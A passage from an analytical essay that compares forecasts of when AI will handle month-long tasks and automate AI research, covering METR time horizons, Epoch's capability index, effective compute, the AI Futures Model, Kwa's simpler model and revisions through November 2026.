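| ECI | 14 points a year | 4.3 months | June 2027 | June 2027 |
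| ECI | 15 points a year | 4.0 months | May 2027 | June 2027 |
| Effective compute | 13-fold a year, power 0.74 | 4.4 months | June 2027 | July 2027 |
| Effective compute | 13-fold a year, power 0.62 | 5.2 months | October 2027 | August 2027 |
| Effective compute | 13-fold a year, power 0.44 | 7.4 months | June 2028 | January 2028 |

Starting from the newer model makes the late dates earlier and most of the early dates later. The horizon grew from 12 hours to 40 in just under eight months, doubling every 4.5 months, so projections that assumed faster growth now look slightly too early and those that assumed slower growth look too late.

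Two measurements are too few to establish a new trend, though. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 9 hours instead of 12, the pace since then has been 3.6 months per doubling after all. There is some reason to suspect that the 12-hour estimate was too high. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* noticed that the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 lay on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, while its 50% horizon had jumped. One of them reported that some METR staff also thought noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates.

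### Where the gaps come from

Each calculation in the table starts from a time horizon, ends at a time horizon and assumes constant rates. The index and compute projections therefore reduce to the same multiplication as the direct one, with a doubling time worked out from other numbers:

index: 12 × (points per doubling) / (points per year)

compute: 12 × ln 2 / (p × ln G)

Both are in months. G is the factor by which effective compute grows each year, and p is the power in the conversion. The starting value and the threshold are the same in every row, so only the rates and the conversions can make rows in the same column differ.

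The eleven-month gap between May 2027 and April 2028 comes entirely from the assumed rate of progress, because both rows use METR's scale and differ only in the years used to estimate the trend. The seven-month row is also a slightly odd forecast, because it starts from the level that models reached through fast progress and then assumes that the old pace returned right after Opus 4.6 came out.

If the index rises 15 points a year, it gives the same date as a horizon that doubles every four months. This is weak confirmation, because the conversion of 5 points per doubling came from the same generation of models as METR's trend. The date becomes March 2027 at 4.5 points per doubling, as in the formula from Ho and colleagues, and September 2027 at 6.5 points, which is about what Donahue's sample of recent models implies.

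GPT-6 Astra offers a small test of these conversions. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it an ECI of 166, which is 16 points above GPT-5. Starting from GPT-5's 203 minutes, the three conversions predict these horizons:

- 40 hours at 4.5 points per doubling
- 31 hours at 5 points
- 19 hours at 6.5 points

The reported horizon is about 40 hours, so the older formula came closest, even though this model was released more than a year after the models it was based on. That is encouraging, but it is a result for only one model.

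A second problem is which index to use. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, and Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower than Astra overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. If a point means the same on all these indices, Astra's 6-point difference between mathematics and software engineering equals about five months of progress. A milestone made of software tasks seems to call for the software index, but the 5-point rule is for the general index.

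The gap between the index date of May 2027 and the central compute date of October 2027 depends mostly on how fast effective compute grows. Kwa's 2.6-fold figure is lower than the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI found for leading models up to 2024. Using 4.5 instead moves the October date to June 2027. Keeping 2.6 but cutting the efficiency gain from 5-fold to 3.5-fold moves the October date to January 2028. With the most extreme estimates of the efficiency gain, the date is July 2030 (no gain) or December 2026 (50-fold).

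The conversion matters about as much. Swapping one Llama family's power for another's moves the date from Opus 4.6 by up to a year.

A change in the pace of research would also change the compute date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if AI doubles the overall pace by improving algorithms alone, algorithmic progress has to go more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Kwa's rates give a similar figure. Doubling the growth of effective compute on a logarithmic scale means going from 13-fold to 169-fold a year. With hardware still growing 2.6-fold, the efficiency gain would have to rise from 5-fold to 65-fold, which is 2.6 times as fast on the same scale. If the best public models improved at that doubled rate, the central compute date from GPT-6 Astra would move from August 2027 to March 2027.

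Uncertainty in the starting value shifts every date in the column. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, the low end gives October 2027 and the high end gives July 2026. The high end now looks much too high, because July 2026 has passed without the milestone and a horizon of 66 hours in February is hard to reconcile with 40 hours for a stronger model months later. An error in the human timings would be harder to spot, because it could shift old and new models together. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at the recent pace.

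### When compute only repeats the index

The compute dates in the table at least use a growth rate that comes from outside the index. If a forecaster inferred that rate from the index instead, the resulting dates would not provide an independent check on it.

In Ho and colleagues' conversion, the index rises by k, which averages 0.168, for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute accounts for the whole yearly gain of 0.55 index points, its logarithm must rise by 0.55/0.168 = 3.27 a year, which means effective compute grows about 26-fold each year.

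Now use that rate to date the working month. From 12 hours, the milestone is 0.71 index points away on Ho and colleagues' scale. Converting to compute means dividing the distance by k, and the yearly rate has already been divided by k:

(0.71 / k) / (0.55 / k) = 0.71 / 0.55 = 1.3 years

Because k cancels, both scales give late May 2027 when projected from Opus 4.6, even if k is badly wrong. At the lowest slope, 0.12, the milestone requires about 380 times as much effective compute, which grows 98-fold a year. At the highest, 0.20, it requires 35 times as much, and growth is 16-fold. These slopes imply very different accounts of how AI improves, but they all give the same day. A reader who saw the index and effective compute cross their thresholds in May 2027 on two separate charts might easily mistake them for independent evidence.

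The same thing can happen with the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues use their theory and their measured slope between compute and horizon to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 14-fold. At their slope of 0.45, the horizon then doubles every 7.0 months, which is the trend they set out to explain. A compute forecast built from these numbers would put the milestone in April 2028, the same date as in the first row of the table, and would add no new information.

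Kwa's 5-fold figure is less circular but not fully independent, because it draws on other timelines models and researchers generally infer efficiency from how well models perform. Only the hardware part of the rate is based on things people can count, such as chips and spending. Under Kwa's assumptions, hardware accounts for 37% of the yearly growth in the logarithm of effective compute. An independent estimate of the rest would require training models with old and new methods and comparing how much compute each needs for the same result.

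### Weeks, months and success rates

Ho and colleagues appear to have meant calendar weeks when they projected a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, and their 95% confidence interval, from 2.6 to 30 weeks, confirms it. (Working weeks would make the horizon about two doublings shorter.)

They estimate that the index grows by 0.45 to 0.67 points a year. Starting from GPT-5's score of 2.65, three years of growth at those rates gives scores of 4.00 and 4.66, which their formula converts into 439 and about 5,020 hours. That is 2.6 and 30 calendar weeks, exactly the published interval. In working weeks, it would be 11 and 125.

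The central figure, a horizon of 17 calendar weeks, fits less well. It requires a score of 4.5, but growth of 0.55 points a year leads to only about 4.3. This may be because 17 is an average over uncertain growth rates, and the longest horizons pull such an average up.

The projection for October 2028 is about 2,860 hours, but a reader who took the 17 weeks as working weeks would think it was 680. Counting back at Ho and colleagues' pace of 4.1 months per doubling, that reader would date the one-month horizon to early 2028, while the projection puts it in spring 2027.

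"Month" has the same ambiguity, and the choice of success rate adds another. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is 5.5 times the second, or 2.5 doublings. If that ratio holds, a model with an 80% horizon of one working month would have a 50% horizon of more than five working months.

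This table starts from GPT-6 Astra and changes only the meaning of a one-month horizon.

| Meaning of "one month" | Doublings left | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | 2.1 | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| Calendar month, 50% success | 4.2 | February 2028 | March 2029 |
| Working month, 80% success | 4.5 | April 2028 | May 2029 |
| Calendar month, 80% success | 6.6 | December 2028 | August 2030 |

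At the faster pace, changing the definition of a "month-long task" moves the date by eighteen months. The dates in the first table, all projected from the same model, differ by only eight months across every scale, rate and conversion. Two forecasters who disagree about when AI will do such tasks should probably check whether they define them the same way before comparing trends.

The 80% rows are less certain because they assume a constant gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR says that the two trends are very similar and expects the same at higher reliability. The commenters who saw the 50% horizon pull ahead thought the two were no longer rising together. If they are right, the 80% dates are too early, but the gap may not have changed if noise made the 50% figure too high.

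Naam gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, converted from the ECI, which leads to a much earlier date. A working month is 2.6 doublings longer, so at four months per doubling AI would reach it in July 2027, nine months before the date in the table. But if the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons still held, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 146 hours, almost the full month, whereas METR's November figure was about a week. Either the conversion is too generous, which seems likelier, or the two horizons have moved very close together, for which there is little other evidence.

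The month is also the time a newcomer would need, because METR times people who don't know the project. An AI would need a measured horizon longer than a month to do work that takes a month for an engineer who knows the project.

### Published dates for the same milestone

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short online summary of METR's research, gives a range of 2027 to 2031 for when AI will be able to handle month-long expert tasks. Every date in the first table falls inside that range, which is wide enough to be consistent with almost any view of the recent speed-up.

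Whitfill and colleagues project that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2029 if past trends continue. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6 at the same seven-month doubling time gives an earlier date, April 2028, because the two projections start from different measurements. A seven-month trend from GPT-5's original measurement would have reached only about 4 hours by February 2026. Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, which put it 1.5 doublings, or nearly eleven months, ahead of that trend. Part of that lead came from METR's new tasks, which raised GPT-5's own measured horizon by more than half a doubling.

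Their other date is 2033, if investment in compute slows. They took OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, assumed compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards, and scaled the horizon's growth in proportion.

OpenAI's projected compute stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then falls behind. On the slow trend, AI has not reached the milestone by then, so the remaining progress takes years longer. Requiring 80% success increases the delay from four years to seven, because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins. On the fast trend, AI reaches a working month at 50% success in 2027, before the slowdown, so there is almost no delay. A later shortage of compute therefore matters less for this milestone if a forecaster thinks AI is improving faster now.

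Their model rules out AI labor speeding up algorithmic progress on a limited supply of chips. If that happened, the 2033 date would be too late.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* projected a horizon of about six working months for early 2028 if the pace of early 2026 continued through 2027. Going from one month to six takes 2.6 doublings, so at the post's rate of about 3.5 months each, AI would reach one month around April 2027. The post's best guess was that progress would slow first, as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. If the horizon went back to doubling every seven months from GPT-6 Astra's level, it would reach one working month around the end of 2027.

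In a more recent economics paper, *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) ask whether coding agents will let companies build software they now buy. They find that the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, almost the same as METR's 131. At that rate, the horizon reaches one working month in June 2027, whether extrapolated from Opus 4.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

Malo and colleagues describe their projections as an extrapolation of capability, not a forecast that customers will switch. They are interested in the point at which building and maintaining a tool costs a company less than buying one. That cost includes writing the software, checking it, connecting it to other systems, keeping it running and paying for its failures, and a longer time horizon may lower some of these costs much more than others. In a survey they cite, 32% of respondents said their organization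 had already skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. For those companies and those tools, building became cheaper than buying while the longest time horizons were still far short of a month.

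## Dates from models of the causes of progress

Forecasters who extend a trend line assume that whatever has been improving AI will keep doing so at the same pace. A structural model instead represents the causes of progress: chips, researchers, and AI systems that take over part of the researchers' work. Forecasters can use it to work out what happens if one of these grows faster or runs short. They still have to decide where on a scale the milestone falls, and those using structural models have placed it at quite different points.

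### Thresholds in training compute

Early forecasters had no long record of AI abilities to extend, so they took their threshold from the human brain. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second and predicted human-level AI for 2010, which he changed to 2040 in 1999. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a brain. Cotra then projected the growth of compute and algorithmic efficiency, and got a median of 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

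This threshold already involved a kind of time horizon. Training a model means making small changes to it and checking whether they help. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* recounts that Cotra called the amount of experience needed for each check the "effective horizon length". A next-word prediction can be checked immediately, but a business plan may take years to succeed or fail. The compute threshold could therefore vary by orders of magnitude, depending on what kind of task a forecaster thought the AI had to practice.

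Tom Davidson's takeoff model keeps the brain-based threshold and adds automation. It divides AI research into many tasks and sets how much more effective compute an AI needs to do all of them than to do 20% of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and the remaining gap in compute closes sooner. The model gave a date of 2040 when Davidson built it.

Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. With the newer growth rates, the model's median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier, without any new evidence about the brain. The dates of distant thresholds are very sensitive to growth rates. For example, if the logarithm of effective compute grows linearly from 2020 and would reach a threshold in 2050, doubling its growth rate moves that date to 2035.

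### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, replaces the brain with METR's time horizon. It works roughly like this:

1. The forecaster supplies the leading company's compute and its human workforce for each future year.
2. The model divides the compute in fixed shares between training, experiments and running AI coders. Training compute times software efficiency gives effective compute.
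3. The forecaster extends the time horizon as effective compute grows and decides what horizon is equivalent to Automated Coder. This fixes the effective compute that the milestone requires.
4. As effective compute rises, AI does a growing share of the coding. With more coding labor and more compute, the company runs more experiments.
5. The model multiplies the experiments by "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and interpreting them. The product is research effort, which raises software efficiency and therefore effective compute.

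The last step uses a standard equation from the economics of research:

S′ = (research effort) × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, S′ is its rate of increase, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. The growth rate, S′/S, equals research effort divided by S^β, so the same effort produces less growth as software improves.

If research effort has been growing steadily and AI suddenly doubles it, software efficiency grows twice as fast at first, but its growth rate then gradually returns to its old level. In the long run, S ends up 2^(1/β) times as high as it would have been. If β is 0.5, that is a fourfold gain, or about ten months of progress when efficiency improves 5-fold a year. To sustain a faster pace, AI has to multiply research effort by a factor that keeps growing.

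The project uses the time horizon to set the distance to Automated Coder, and measures that distance in effective compute, rather than time, because it doesn't expect the inputs to keep growing as they have. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland points out that companies can't keep tripling their research staff or raising their spending on chips at the recent pace into the 2030s. If AI hasn't automated much research by then, each doubling of the horizon will take more calendar time.

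Some readers of the model would rather extrapolate trends over time. One of them suggested that a forecaster who had modeled the causes of progress in semiconductors in 1990 would have done worse than one who simply extended Moore's law. Across 62 technologies, however, Nagy and colleagues (2013) found that cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. The two did almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially over time, so past data provide little evidence about what happens when growth in the inputs slows.

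The model also defines time horizon more strictly than METR does, counting an AI as successful only if it does the task at least as efficiently as a person would. A one-year horizon is therefore harder to reach in the model than on METR's chart.

### One parameter, two decades

Forecasters who use the model must choose a value for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets. At 0.9, each doubling takes 10% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the one before, and at 1, every doubling takes the same number.

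In the METR note that introduced a simpler model, Thomas Kwa reports that this parameter alone could move the date for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. One user who set it so that every doubling is equally difficult got 2042. A run at 0.99, which still makes each doubling slightly easier than the last, gave January 2040.

How much the assumption of constant difficulty changes the date depends on the other settings. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's settings gave 2029 for Automated Coder, and switching to constant difficulty moved the date to 2034. Keeping constant difficulty but shortening the current doubling time to about four months brought it back to 2030, because a faster current trend leaves less time for the shape of the curve to affect the date.

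The choice of threshold affects the date less if each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Thresholds of 3 years and 125 years were both in use when the model came out. Measured in working time, they are 13.8 and 19.2 doublings above GPT-5's original 80% horizon of 25 minutes. If every doubling takes 5.5 months, the two dates are two and a half years apart. If the first takes 5.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the dates are less than six months apart. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland, made the same point, saying that the exact threshold hardly matters once the curve is approaching infinity.

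The forecast then depends mostly on a number nobody has measured. Lifland told AXRP that he chose it by asking himself how hard it would be to get from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, compared with getting from 100-year tasks to 500-year ones. He fitted the parameter to his answers before seeing what date they implied, and also gave a little weight to past data. He arrived at a 90% chance that doublings get easier and a 10% chance that they stay the same or get harder. In the earlier model behind *AI 2027*, the project's scenario of April 2025, he had given 45% to easier doublings, 45% to constant ones and 10% to harder ones.

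The forecast was a careful guess, but another careful forecaster could put the milestone many years later. Lifland says forecasts can't avoid depending on people's intuitions until forecasters find a trend that more of them agree on how to extend.

### Kwa's model without time horizons

Kwa's response was to leave out the time horizon. His model of February 2026 has 8 parameters against the AI Futures Model's 33, and links automation directly to effective compute:

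S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v(log(C × S) − log E))

C is compute, S is software efficiency and L is human labor. The fraction of AI research that AI can do is f, and E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when f is 0.9, the whole workforce concentrates on a tenth of the tasks, and each of those gets ten times as much labor as it would without automation. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labor and compute contribute, and v is how quickly automation responds to effective compute.

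Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026, and that 1/v was between 1.5 and 4.2. An example with the middle values and a constant growth rate shows how the model works. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation raises the log-odds by 5.1. With 1/v at 2.85, the natural logarithm of effective compute has to rise by 5.1 × 2.85 ≈ 14.6, which is about a two-million-fold increase. At Kwa's initial growth rate of 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years, until September 2031.

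The full model gives a median in 2032. This is later partly because Kwa assumes that compute growth slows after 2029. Automation speeds up research, but software also gets harder to improve, and in the simulations software efficiency grows slightly slower than exponentially.

The date is far less sensitive to parameter values than the AI Futures Model's date. At constant growth, varying 1/v across its whole range moves the date between the end of 2028 and spring 2034. In Kwa's analysis, the median moves past 2036 only if automation is slow and software quickly gets harder to improve. But the range is small partly because the model has no parameter that could make progress take off before automation does. Kwa also spent only about 15 hours on the project and says he may change some of the values.

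#### How much of the difference comes from the metric?

The two models date different milestones, so the gap between their dates can't all be attributed to dropping the time horizon. Automated Coder covers only coding, while Kwa was dating something closer to a Superhuman AI Researcher. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's medians were about the start of 2030 for Automated Coder and 2031 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The difference in milestones therefore accounts for about a year of the gap between Kokotajlo's 2030 and Kwa's 2032.

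The remaining year could come from an assumption that has little to do with either metric. In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve levels off at 105% by default, so AI reaches 100% at some finite level of ability. Kwa's curve levels off at 100%, so it never reaches full automation. If we put the 105% ceiling into Kwa's equations and keep the same middle values, full automation arrives about twenty months before the original curve reaches 99%, which is more than the year left to explain.

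Kwa's choice of 99% automation as the threshold also affects the date. On his curve, each tenfold cut in the work left for people takes another two and a half years, so automation reaches 90% at the start of 2029 and 99.9% in spring 2034.

Other differences between the models move the date in opposite directions. Kwa assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, which delays the milestone. He also lets labor and compute substitute for each other more easily than the AI Futures Model does, which brings the milestone forward. Nobody has swapped the models' parts one at a time, so the exact contribution of each to the gap is unknown. Still, the metric seems to affect the spread of the forecast more than its central date. Kwa concludes that the complex model's results are fairly robust to simplification.

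### Measuring the speed-up directly

Kwa argues that rough estimates of uplift, meaning how much faster people work with AI, can pin down a date better than time horizons can. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project had also come to prefer uplift to other methods for dating Automated Coder. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one, which is the speed that AI adds, grows exponentially.

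Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 for coding, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The added part (the uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The choice of threshold affects the date much less than it does with time horizons. The full model's median threshold is 32, and using that instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months.

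However, direct measures may be no more precise, because people disagree about today's value. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. With everything else the same, an uplift of 4 gives a date of September 2027, and an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030.

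Better studies may not fix this. Filan, who worked at METR when the interview was recorded, said METR could no longer really measure uplift because hardly anyone would give up AI for the comparison. Self-reports are easier to collect, but people have overestimated how much AI helps them. A constant exaggeration would have a limited effect on the trend, but one that grew as AI became more popular would make the doubling time look too short.

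Kwa is probably right that uplift is the better scale for placing the threshold. The time horizon is still better for measuring current AI capability, at least on tasks that METR can time.

### AI 2027's two methods

*AI 2027* had already used two methods to date the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a more demanding version of Automated Coder. A superhuman coder would be worth as much to a company as 30 copies of each of its human programmers, all working 30 times as fast.

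The first method extended METR's 80% time horizon. The forecasters made their own estimates of the doubling time and the threshold, then allowed for the chance that doubling times would shrink and that AI would speed up research. Their intervals for the threshold were very wide. One expert's central estimate was six weeks, with an 80% interval from 16 to 4,000 hours, a range of eight doublings. Lifland's interval extended to 1,200 years because he thought AI might need a horizon that long on METR's artificial tasks to do a few months of real work.

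With Lifland's middle values, this method gave January 2027 if doublings shrank and September 2028 if they didn't.

The second method began with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would reach the top of the benchmark, then added the time needed to close each remaining gap between such an AI and a superhuman coder. The gaps included handling bigger projects and working without quick feedback. Lifland's median from this fuller analysis was December 2028. A METR researcher who helped with the forecast got October 2027, and the average for three forecasters at the company FutureSearch was January 2032.

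The dates depended more on the forecaster than on the method. Lifland's two methods gave dates three months to two years apart, depending on the curve, while different forecasters using the second method gave dates more than four years apart. The two methods also weren't independent, because one of the gaps was the ability to do longer tasks.

The name *AI 2027* came from the year in which the forecast distributions peaked. Most of the medians were later because the distributions had long tails toward later years. Lifland's median, after allowing for factors outside the models, was 2030, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. Two people can report dates more than a year apart from the same distribution if one gives the peak and the other the median.

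The blogger titotal published a long critique of the time-horizon model and advised readers to look for plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that they had never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that the alternative to modeling was "vibes". This is a fair argument for building a model but a weak one for any particular date, and the project soon changed its own date by years.

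#### Five years later on the same metric

With Lifland's middle values, the AI Futures Model dated the superhuman coder to December 2031. The time-horizon method in *AI 2027* had given a date nearly five years earlier, January 2027, for the same milestone, with the same metric and forecaster.

The project attributed about two of those years to a smaller modeled effect from AI speeding up research. The old model assumed that a twofold speed-up in research would produce a lasting twofold speed-up in software progress, even though improvements get harder to find. It also overestimated how much AI would help in the years before the milestone, partly because of a bug. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did accounting for the compute that experiments need. The last year came from new parameter estimates.

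Slower-than-expected growth in the time horizon accounted for only 0.6 years of the difference between the two dates. Almost all of the other four-plus years came from changes in how the project modeled the causes of progress, so the choice of capability metric explains very little of the difference.

### Revisions through November 2026

In 2026 the dates reversed direction, and this time new measurements caused much of the change. The table shows medians after each forecaster adjusted for factors outside the model.

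| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

April's revision came mostly from METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to METR's new tasks and added three new models, all of which fit the faster trend since 2024. Kokotajlo also cut his threshold to one year, so it is hard to tell how much of his shift came from data. Lifland's shift is a better guide to the effect of the data, because the update lists no change to his threshold. He shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and his median moved by about a year and a half.

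In August, the project added the uplift and revenue methods to the time horizon method, and the medians moved by only six or seven months. Part of that shift may come from a change of definition, because the forecasts now assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down. The project also began to show its results as ECI scores, treating the ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, set to match the current score of 161 and the current growth of 15 points a year. The ECI and effective compute therefore can't give different dates within the model.

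#### The November forecast

November's revision was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and he was the most bullish of the group. By 10 November, everyone in it thought the milestone would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report on Anthropic the biggest single source of the change. They dated the milestone in several ways:

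| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's report | February 2027 |

The last date comes from running the model many times with different parameters and keeping only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the date later, because it excluded runs in which the speed-up had grown much faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

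Because of the filter, the forecast depends heavily on the AI speed-up of 1.7, which comes from METR's guess about how much of the doubling at Anthropic was due to AI. Applying the same share to the lower AECI estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, gives a speed-up of only 1.3. A filter set to 1.3 would have kept a different set of runs, most of them presumably slower.

The case for 1.7 rests on more than the index. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. They also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, so they can't tell how much the forecast would change if the AECI estimate were wrong.

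The same number is hard to reconcile with Kwa's model. In his equations, automation multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency by (1 / (1 − f))^α, where f is the share of research that AI does. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, with compute still growing 2.6-fold a year, software efficiency has to improve about 2.1 times as fast as in Kwa's baseline. With α at about 0.21, the middle of his range, this requires 35 times as much labor on each remaining task, which means AI would already be doing 97% of the research at Anthropic. Even with the highest α in the range, it would be doing 88%.

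That is very hard to reconcile with a median date of 2032 for 99%, or with METR's staff finding that none of the evaluations AI designed in November were useful. Either labor matters more to research than Kwa assumed, or AI is contributing less to Anthropic's pace than METR guessed.

Cotra gets a more believable picture from the same report by weighting labor and experiment compute equally. Doubling overall progress then requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast at first, and perhaps ten times as fast after several months, once the easier ideas are used up. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Cotra's speed-up is in time, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers. So the 35 and the 10 may be closer than they look, but the amount of automation each implies still depends on guesses about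 how research works.

Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why the results had differed so much from their model's predictions, but couldn't reach a strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but does not go as far, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He questions whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on the AECI graph, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a faster internal pace for months. On this view, much of November's revision was overdue and some of it went too far. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if companies did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to such a researcher by the end of 2028.

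## How past forecasts on each scale turned out

Past forecasts give little reason to trust one scale more than another. Trends extended from 2024 were too low on both the composite index and the time horizon, by similar amounts. One forecaster predicted 2026 values on both scales, and the index prediction has been more accurate so far, but by little more than the measurement error. Nobody appears to have scored a forecast of effective compute over the same period.

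### Trends extended from 2024

Ho and colleagues tested their index by extending the trend in the best models up to September 2024 and comparing it with the models of the following year, which scored slightly higher than the trend predicted. They deliberately chose a date that made forecasting hard, because OpenAI was just introducing reasoning models, and every later model that set a record on the index was a reasoning model. Measurement error is modest. For o3, a record-setting model of April 2025, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5 on the ECI, or about six weeks of progress either way.

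Malo and colleagues ran a similar check on the time horizon. They fitted a trend to the leading models of 2023 and 2024, and all eight later frontier models exceeded it. The median horizon was 3.6 times as long as predicted, a difference of 1.8 doublings, or about a year of progress at seven months per doubling. They warn that the choice of models and changes in METR's tasks may explain part of the difference.

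"Slightly higher" and "3.6 times as long" are in different units, so they don't show that the index was much more predictable. A fairer comparison uses the same two models on both scales. Suppose a forecaster had started from GPT-4o in May 2024 and assumed that both scales would keep their old pace until GPT-5 came out 15 months later. The old pace for the index was 0.352 points a year, which is Ho and colleagues' estimate for the period before April 2024. For the horizon, it was one doubling every seven months.

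| Scale | Predicted for GPT-5 | Measured | Extra time needed at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 2.20 | 2.65 | 15 months |
| Time horizon | 30 minutes | 203 minutes | 19 months |

With the 137 minutes that METR first measured for GPT-5, the horizon's delay would also be 15 months. The old trends failed about equally badly. (Ho and colleagues' own projection came closer, probably because it included the models of mid-2024, when the index had already started to rise faster.)

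Nobody made these forecasts in 2024. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, and the index came later that year. Researchers designed both scales when they already knew most of the models on them, so it is less impressive that the trends look smooth.

Malo and colleagues also used models released up to April 2026 to project when the 50% horizon would reach one working week. The trend since 2023 gave December 2026, and the trend since 2019 gave November 2027. Faisal relays a horizon of about one working week for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. The first date was therefore about three months too late, and the second more than a year too late. A three-month error is well within the uncertainty in METR's task lengths.

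Fitting a trend to the most recent years doesn't always produce a good forecast. The trend fitted to 2023 and 2024 was also a recent trend, and it did badly.

Reacting quickly to each new model can also cause false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress at a known pace and tested whether their method could detect a change. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported a speed-up in 38% of the simulations that didn't have one.

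### One forecaster, two scales

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run pace implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case the faster recent pace continued.

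Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR first estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours, then lowered this to 12 after fixing a problem in its statistical model. On a steady path to 24 hours, the best model would have been at about 6.5 hours in early February. That is within METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6, so the estimate alone didn't refute the forecast. Cotra found the individual tasks more convincing. Of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

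In March, Cotra wrote that 24 hours was no longer very plausible and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. A model released in April scored 17.4 hours, which was beyond the range METR could measure reliably. By November, METR had used longer tasks to estimate GPT-6 Astra's figure at about 40 hours.

The January median was therefore 0.7 doublings too low. The result is close to Cotra's 80th percentile, and a well-calibrated forecaster should see a result at least that high one time in five. The March guess may turn out slightly too high. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the best public models will have horizons of 70 to 80 hours by the end of December.

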